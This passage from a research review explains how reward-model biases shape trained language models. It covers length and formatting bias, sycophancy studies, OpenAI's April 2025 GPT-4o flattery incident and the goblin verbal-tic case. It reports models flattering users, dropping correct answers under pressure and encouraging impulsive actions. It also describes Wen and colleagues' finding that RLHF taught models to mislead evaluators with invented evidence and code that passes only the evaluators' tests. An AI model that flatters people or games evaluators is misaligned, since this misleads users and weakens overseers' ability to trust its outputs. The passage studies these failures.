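| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The evidence for the 2% figure for WebGPT is weak, because few responses after training were as short as those before it. The share was still only 15% with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths before and after training closer together. The share for Stack may be larger because its responses were already near the length limit.

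The last row comes from replacing the reward model with a formula,

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a response of 100 tokens earns 0.64 and one of 156 earns 1. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on a learned reward model. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may have liked length too. But that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by adding detail.

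They came closest to a causal test when they balanced the training data. They discarded comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length, then trained new reward models and policies. On Stack, the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary PPO policy's answers 57% of the time. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias caused the longer answers, although balancing also reduced the amount of training data.

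The results were weaker on the other two sets. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the policy's average length only from 94 tokens to 82. On WebGPT the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing, and the paper reports no policy trained on it. Singhal and colleagues followed individual comparisons through training and found a likely reason. The reward models learned little from most comparisons, and their confident predictions usually favoured the longer response, even when people had chosen the shorter one.

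These results come from small models and reward models from 2023. More recently, Lamparth and colleagues used the leading Skywork reward model, without a length penalty, to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Average response length rose from 192 to 204 tokens. This increase is much smaller than those in 2023, but training cut responses off at 256 tokens, which left little room for a larger one. The run provides no evidence that the Skywork model's lower scores for padded mathematics answers make policies terse.

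### Policies copy a taste for bold type and lists

Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test by planting a bias. They removed the relevant formatting from a set of comparisons, then added a small number of pairs in which the responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one was preferred. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold type rose from 57.5% to 88%. With the same proportion of pairs for lists, its preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%.

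They then used four reward models to train copies of the same policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One reward model had no planted bias, one favoured lists, one favoured bold type, and one favoured both. Each copy wrote five responses to each of 59,000 prompts and was trained by direct preference optimisation on the responses its reward model scored highest and lowest. Adding bold-type pairs to the reward model's training data made the policy use more bold type, and adding both kinds of pairs made it use more lists and more bold type. Because only the planted pairs differed, this shows that the bias passed from the comparisons to the reward model and on to the policy.

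Even the reward model with no planted bias made both kinds of formatting more common. Removing formatted responses from its training data had left a slight preference for bold type. The policy already used a lot of formatting, so a small advantage may have been enough to increase it.

Formatting increased faster when the policy kept writing new responses during training. Zhang and colleagues started from a different Llama model that used less formatting, and trained it with the reward model that favoured both bold type and lists. PPO and repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation led to more formatting than a single round did, with the same total number of prompts. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the policy used about as much formatting as one trained in a single round on 60,000, and further rounds increased it. No PPO run used an unbiased reward model for comparison, so it is unclear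 how much of the increase under PPO came from the planted pairs. The policy experiments covered bold type and lists but not emoji or links.

### Confidence did not follow in one test

In the run by Lamparth and colleagues without a length penalty, training did not make the policy more overconfident, although the reward model's bias against hedging gave a reason to expect that it would. The reward model was the same Skywork model that loses 27 points of accuracy when the right answer is hedged. The researchers asked the policy 1,000 trivia questions and had it state the probability that each answer was correct. Its average stated confidence was 81% before training and 80% afterwards, and its accuracy stayed at 56%.

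This is a single small experiment, with 600 training steps. It measured the probabilities the policy stated when asked, but the reward model is biased against phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". A policy could stop using those phrases without changing the probabilities it states. And if the policy rarely used such phrases in its responses to the training prompts, the reward model would have had little to discourage. A stronger test would train the same policy on two versions of the reward model, one with the bias and one without.

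In the same run, the policy abandoned 65% of its correct answers when a user questioned them, measured before training. After training without a length penalty, it abandoned 58%. This doesn't settle whether the reward model's bias towards agreement can spread to the policy, because questioning an answer afterwards is different from suggesting a wrong one beforehand.

Fein and colleagues say that reward models' biases about answer order and writing style could affect policies, but they did not test this. A reward model that favours the first option in a list could teach a policy to choose it more often. A preference for familiar writing might also help explain why Malik and colleagues got better results when the reward model and the policy came from the same base model. The reason could equally be that a reward model judges its own family's responses more accurately, and the correlations with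 style don't show which explanation is right.

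## Why does training on approval produce flattery?

People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them. A reward model that learns from their choices scores answers higher for agreeing, and training on those scores can make a language model sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Researchers have found evidence for each of these steps. But they have also found sycophancy in models trained without RLHF, so training on approval can't be the only cause.

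### The first measurements

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote prompts in which a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks for the model's view on politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models repeated the user's view more often. Later papers disagree about what the study found on RLHF. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that RLHF made Anthropic's models more sycophantic. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) write that the study's large pretrained models already agreed with users and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it.

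*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* repeated the test on Google's PaLM models. Going from 8 billion to 62 billion weights increased sycophancy by 19.8%, and going to 540 billion added another 10.0%. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions also increased it at every size, and neither this fine-tuning nor the increase in size involves a reward model.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in more realistic conversations with five chatbots: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The chatbots praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and criticised it more if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested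 a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. The chatbots often went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, even though the chatbots could name the right one when asked.

### Do people choose flattering answers?

The developers of all five chatbots had used human feedback in training, so Sharma and colleagues examined which traits that feedback favours. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 traits, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on these traits correctly predicted 71.3% of people's choices on new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion weights. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive traits, though not always the top one. Being more truthful also made a response more likely to be chosen.

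No single trait changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can greatly amplify a small preference. If people choose the agreeing response 56% of the time when all else is equal, a calibrated reward model scores it 0.24 points higher. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy's odds of agreeing are then about 124 times what they were before RLHF.

The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. This figure is weak evidence that the reward model prefers agreement itself, because the corrections gave no explanation and the researchers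 had picked each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher. But for the hardest misconceptions, the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers also usually preferred the corrections that came with an explanation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They could not look anything up, and they were not the people who held the mistaken belief. More labels from people in the same position would therefore not remove the problem.

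Selecting responses with this reward model had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3, a method called best-of-n sampling. With more responses to choose from, its picks were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. The reward model did better still when the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers. But when they told the policy to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 responses on the hardest misconceptions, the reward model's top choice was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a judge that always ranked truthful responses higher.

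Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. It already did both at the start of that stage, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

More recent work suggests that preference data contains less flattery than these results might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded agreement with the user in Anthropic's comparisons, Arena votes and Community Alignment, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward model trained on such data would correctly favour agreement in some conversations, but it causes harm when it gives the same bonus to agreement with a false claim.

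### How biased labels make a policy more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the share of the reference model's responses that agree. Let m_agree and m_correct be the average of e^(r/β) among the agreeing and correcting responses. The best policy under the RLHF objective then agrees with probability

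new share = p · m_agree / (p · m_agree + (1 − p) · m_correct).

This is larger than p exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct. Because e^(r/β) grows quickly with the score, the highest-scoring responses influence these averages most. Agreement therefore becomes more common if agreeing responses are over-represented among the highest-scoring responses. Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule based on each response's rank. Neither method can produce agreement if the reference model never agrees with the false belief.

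When the KL penalty is very strong (large β), e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so agreement increases if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections.

Shapira and colleagues then traced this difference in average scores back to the labels. For each pair of an agreeing response and a correction, let P be the probability that a labeller chooses the agreeing response. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, then

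average score of agreeing responses − average score of corrections = average of ln(P / (1 − P)).

The reward model therefore reproduces the labellers' average bias exactly. Even if their choices only approximately follow the Bradley-Terry model, the bias enters the scores as long as it is large enough compared with the reward model's prediction errors.

Labellers can prefer agreement in most comparisons without making this average positive. Suppose that all corrections score 0 and that nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, which gives them a score of 0.41. The remaining one in ten are so clumsy that they win only 1% of the time, so they score −4.60. Labellers then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average score is −0.09 because the clumsy responses score so far below 0.

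In this example, the average scores suggest that training will make agreement less common, but that happens only if β is above about 10. With β = 0.05, the best policy drops the clumsy responses and multiplies the odds of agreement by about 3,000. Developers who test a reward model for sycophancy therefore need to look at its highest scores as well as its averages.

The theory doesn't explain why labellers favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a supportive answer may feel better even to a labeller who doesn't share the user's belief. Labellers may also share the user's mistake and choose the answer that matches their own view. In that case, the bias should be strongest when people rate responses to their own prompts, as ChatGPT's users do when they press the thumbs-up button. The paper did not test this conjecture.

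### Measuring the reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all of them with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion weights. The agreeing responses had a higher average score, which they call a positive "reward tilt", on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three models.

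The researchers then used best-of-n sampling with a separate policy. As n grew, sycophancy increased on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on prompts with a negative tilt. A version of the policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from. The sign of the average difference therefore predicted the direction of change here, despite the theoretical limits of averages.

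The 30% to 40% figure is less certain. The researchers instructed the model writing the agreeing responses not to acknowledge that the user might be wrong, which probably made those responses sound more confident. They didn't control for length or tone, so part of the figure may reflect a preference for that style. At least one prompt, which asked for the assistant's favourite colour and suggested blue, had no error to correct. The reward models are small and old, although the newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested also often switched to a user's wrong suggestion.

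Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction. On prompts with a false belief, it subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing response, where

λ = β · ln(m_agree / m_correct),

or zero if that number is negative. In the invented example with β = 0.05, λ is 0.40 points. The penalty cancels the increase exactly, so the policy agrees as often as the reference model did. It doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses within the agreeing group or within the correcting group. The paper proves that, of all policies that don't increase agreement on the prompt, this one is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy.

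The correction therefore preserves as much of the ordinary training as possible, but it doesn't reduce sycophancy that the reference model already has. It also requires a detector that recognises agreement and a way to tell which prompts contain false beliefs. A policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a claim through selective framing. The researchers did not train a policy with the correction, so its practical value is untested.

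### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

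In that statement, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal had probably increased the shift towards sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

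A new signal can do this even if the old one still works. Suppose that flattery lowers the primary score by 0.3 points and raises the ratings score by 0.5. The table shows the effect of giving ratings more weight, with β = 0.05.

| Weight of primary score | Weight of user ratings | Effect of flattery on the total | Effect on the odds of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.22 | Divided by 81 |
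| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.02 | Multiplied by 1.5 |

Only the weights differ between the two rows.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". Outsiders can't check it, because the company did not publish the weights, describe the primary signal in detail or compare the update with a version trained without the ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The explanation is good evidence that the people who trained the model suspected the ratings, but OpenAI didn't say how much the ratings or any other change contributed to the flattery.

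According to OpenAI's account, it released the model because its standard tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, but its pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Managers decided to go with the good results despite the testers' unease. The company later called this "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

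The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users like flattery, a more flattering model will do well on all of these.

### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

Users may also approve of a wrong answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes this more common. Their policies only had to convince people that an answer was correct, and did not have to agree with anything the user believed.

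One task used two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to choose an answer and argue for it, then trained it with PPO. They tried a general reward model based on Arena votes and a specialised one based on people's judgments of similar arguments. The other task was programming, with a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model. Its reward came from an automatic check of whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, rather than from a learned model. The researchers chose this check because people who evaluated programs in a pilot study also relied on a few simple tests.

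They then hired 35 people to evaluate the answers about passages and 10 students to evaluate the programs, and paid them more for correct judgments. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and didn't know whether a response came from before or after RLHF. The last row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| | Passages, general reward model | Passages, specialised reward model | Programming |
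|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong responses that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and kept its arguments consistent, whereas before it had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote for it. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but usually failed the first test an evaluator tried.

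Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Evaluators also spent at least as much time on responses from after RLHF as on those from before. When the models were trained on actual correctness instead, their accuracy improved and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

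The evaluators faced a difficult task, though. Even before RLHF, they were wrong about passages more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With the specialised reward model, they did worse than a coin toss. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when raters don't have time to check an answer. Wen and colleagues did not test experts with more time, and their models are far weaker than today's.

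### Does sycophancy begin before RLHF?

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. They used three tests to compare models from three families whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when a user disputes it. The Perez test measures agreement with users' opinions, and ELEPHANT measures excessive validation and similar behaviour in answers to personal questions. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

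| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
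| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average change was only 0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had a much larger effect, making models more likely to agree with opinions and validate users, but less likely to abandon correct answers. The largest increase in any stage after SFT was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions during its final stage, which used automatically checkable answers.

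Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly different training datasets triggered it. In every model family, the four datasets that triggered it most strongly were all SFT datasets. The researchers call this suggestive but not proof of cause.

These results are strong evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about RLHF with a reward model, because all three developers used direct preference optimisation or a variant of it. They also can't show what training on a signal such as ChatGPT's thumbs ratings would do. SFT may also pass on the effects of earlier approval training. Developers such as OpenAI fine-tune on responses that existing models wrote, and if those models had learned to flatter people, the new model will imitate them.

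Yao and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the conflicting studies. They tested 13 copies of models from five families, taken at different stages of training, and measured how far a user's wrong suggestion reduced a model's preference for the right answer. A suggestion changes the answer only if the reduction is larger than the model's original preference. If a suggestion reduces the preference by 2 points on a logarithmic scale, a model that started at 1 will change its answer and a model that started at 3 will not, although the suggestion affected both equally. Training after pretraining tends to make models more certain, so a count of changed answers can hide how much a user's suggestion still affects them.

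By this measure, every pretrained model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. The tendency to give up an answer in conversation came mainly from later training. When a user simply objected, without offering a reason or another answer, pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every model that had been through later training gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained version, however certain it had been. If the objection named another answer, most of these models abandoned firmly held answers almost as often as uncertain ones, because they were complying with the user rather than weighing new evidence.

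This seems to conflict with the SycEval results, in which pretrained models abandoned correct answers more often than later versions did. But users in SycEval gave increasingly elaborate arguments, including citations, while those in the other test gave no reasons. A pretrained model might keep its answer after an unexplained objection but change it after a persuasive argument. The difference in arguments may not fully explain the results, because the two studies also used different formats for pretrained models, which are not designed for conversation.

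Commercial chatbots have shown the same behaviour since Sharma and colleagues tested them. In their 2025 SycEval study, Fanous and colleagues reported sycophancy in 58% of cases across versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, including cases where the model changed a wrong answer to the right one. In BrokenMath, another test from 2025, Petrov and colleagues asked models to prove false mathematical statements, and even the best model went along with the user 29% of the time. Developers report progress on their own tests. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than its predecessor. These results don't give a single rate for the chatbots people use now, because the tests measure different behaviours and developers have since replaced the models.

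## Why did ChatGPT talk about goblins, and how far do rewarded habits spread?

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins probably began with a reward signal that OpenAI designed to make one optional personality more playful. The signal also favoured metaphors about creatures, which later turned up in conversations that didn't use that personality. Other researchers have trained models to find out how far a habit spreads beyond the situation in which it was learned. Some of their models changed in ways that matter much more than odd vocabulary, but the training differed from ordinary RLHF.

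### How OpenAI found the cause

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that in November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked how often the model used certain verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across both words a few times and asked for them to be added. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, and a rare word can remain rare even after its frequency nearly triples.

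The increase was larger in GPT-5.4, a few months later, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations contained the words. ChatGPT's users could choose a personality for it, such as "Nerdy". Selecting Nerdy added a system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation, with instructions to be playful, love science and make fun of pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere.

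OpenAI reasoned that a general trend in internet language would have spread more evenly. But a prompt asking for playful language could produce such a concentration even if training had not contributed. The figures showed where to look for the cause, but OpenAI still had to examine the rewards themselves.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

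This is the most direct evidence in the case, but it shows only the direction of the preference, not its size. OpenAI did not publish the average bonus or the strength of the KL penalty. The bonus could have been small, because training can greatly amplify a small bonus.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin". A response that mentions a goblin may be more playful in other ways, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. A stricter test would replace each goblin with another comparison, leave the rest of the response unchanged and score it again. OpenAI reported no such test. The habit could have grown even if the signal didn't reward the word itself, since a word can spread just because it appears in better answers, as "AI" did in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues.

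OpenAI did not say how it produced the personality signal. It may have come from a reward model trained on human comparisons, or from a language model instructed to look for nerdiness. The goblins are therefore a good example of a signal that rewarded something unintended, but they don't necessarily show an error in a model of what people like.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

The personality reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, OpenAI tracked how often the model used creature words during training, with and without the prompt. The frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

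The same relative increase can mean very different absolute increases. If the share of responses mentioning goblins rises from 1% to 3% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it, both rates have tripled. For rare words, this pattern is expected if training strengthens a tendency that both kinds of conversation share. It also means that this stage of training did not create the large gap between Nerdy responses and the rest, because tripling both rates leaves their ratio unchanged. Most of that gap must come from the prompt itself or from earlier training.

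OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from training for the Nerdy personality to the model's general behaviour. This is the most likely explanation, but it is still an inference, because something else in the same training run could have raised both rates. OpenAI could have ruled this out by repeating the run without the personality reward, but it did not report doing so.

OpenAI also proposed that a rewarded tic could spread by a second route, supervised fine-tuning. Rewarding the tic makes it more common in the responses a model writes during training. If developers then use some of those responses as fine-tuning examples, the model trained on them produces the tic more readily. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses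 of "frog" were legitimate.

Imitation by itself should not make a tic more common than it is in the examples. It does raise the level from which the next round of reinforcement learning starts. Suppose that people use a word in 0.1% of responses and that reinforcement learning multiplies the rate by f. If a share w of the fine-tuning examples comes from the previous model and people wrote the rest, then, as long as the word stays rare,

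next model's rate ≈ f · [w · previous model's rate + (1 − w) · 0.1%].

The table shows three successive models for f = 3.

| Share of examples from the previous model | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The rate levels off if f · w is less than 1 and keeps climbing until the word is no longer rare if it is more than 1. In the second row, it levels off at about 0.6%. Removing the reward signal does not undo the earlier growth. In the third row, a fourth model would start at nearly 0.6%, almost six times the human rate, before any reinforcement learning.

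These numbers are invented, and the real size of the effect is unknown. The search found the examples in the data, but OpenAI did not measure how much they contributed. To do so, it would have had to train the same model with and without them.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins then became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. Two-thirds of the goblin mentions had come from Nerdy conversations, so they would have declined even if the model had not changed. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data.

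GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit clearly no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. It is less clear whether GPT-5.5 acquired the habit from the fine-tuning examples, the reward signal or both.

OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction banned the six creatures by name, along with all others, unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the tendency is still there. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

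### A controlled test with goblins

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied why some habits spread beyond the setting in which a model learned them and others don't. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins in every answer. In separate runs, they trained the models in sycophancy, short reasoning or cheating on coding tasks. Each run used one of 15 system prompts, which made 120 trained models in all. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning without a reward model, so the experiment is evidence about how habits spread, not about how rewards create them.

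Each model was scored on how narrowly it had learned its habit. The score is the habit's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. A model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and 20% under the others scores 70 points. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while habits learned under some other prompts stayed mostly confined to the prompts they were trained on.

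Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without other instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default would then change the model's behaviour under all prompts. To test this, they ran 10,000 web texts through each model under each prompt before training and averaged the network's internal activity. The further a prompt's average was from the default's, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

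A further experiment gives better evidence of cause. Before teaching a habit under a playful prompt, the researchers trained the model to respond to that prompt as it would by default. Narrowness then fell from 26.0 points to 5.6 for sycophancy, and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating. It fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 for the goblin habit, so the explanation seems to account for goblins less well than for the other two.

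Even without that preparation, a large difference under a playful prompt is consistent with OpenAI's finding, because Zhao and colleagues subtracted one rate from another, whereas OpenAI compared relative increases. A habit can be far more common under one prompt and still grow by the same proportion under all of them.

### Why do language models say "delve"?

The goblin case is unusual because the developer could inspect the rewards. For most overused words, outsiders have to infer the cause from the text. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use had risen between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, and kept those that ChatGPT-3.5 used significantly more than human authors did. This left 21 words, including "intricate", "showcasing" and several forms of "delve". "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences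 per million words.

The words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so Juzek and Ward concluded that the model was probably not just reproducing its training text. A popular theory is that "delve" is common in the English of countries such as Nigeria, where some of the people who rate responses live. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of regional varieties of English, but most varieties had only about a million words each. "Delve" appeared about once in every two million words of the 2020 abstracts, so samples that small could easily miss a real difference.

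Human feedback remained a possible cause of the overuse. The researchers asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words, and found no significant preference overall. When an abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, people tended to prefer the other one, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a different model and better materials. They had two versions of a small Llama model complete 9,853 abstracts, one from before Meta's fine-tuning and preference training and one from after. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Almost all the words that became significantly more common were also more common than in the abstracts' real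 endings. A few of the increases had ordinary explanations. "Radar", for example, increased because some of the abstracts were about radar.

For the second part of the study, they made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, with one abstract in each pair containing many more of these words. They recruited 400 raters, mostly from Africa because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. They discarded nearly half of the ratings, many of them from people who had failed attention checks. In the remaining ratings, people chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

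If the people who rated responses for Meta had the same preference, it could have a large effect, since with β = 0.05 it would multiply the odds of such a text by nearly 7. But it is uncertain whether the preference exists. It is statistically significant in a simple test that treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. The researchers also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. They reported a highly significant result, but it only shows that the figure differs from zero, and having no preference would mean a figure of 50%. The regression's standard error is about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 49% to 55%, so an even split is still possible.

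The results for individual words are also puzzling. "Nuanced" had increased in use more than any other word, but raters chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" did in the earlier study.

Preference training is a plausible cause of these habits, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the goblins' origin. The two versions of Llama differed in supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. Juzek and Ward argue that nothing is known to link the fine-tuning to overused words, but without a test it can't be ruled out. In its account of GPT-5.5, OpenAI says fine-tuning examples played a part in a similar habit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research and public discussion up to 1 October 2026 in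 *Verbal tics in frontier language models*. They describe the mechanism as still unsettled and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models.

### When style affects more than style

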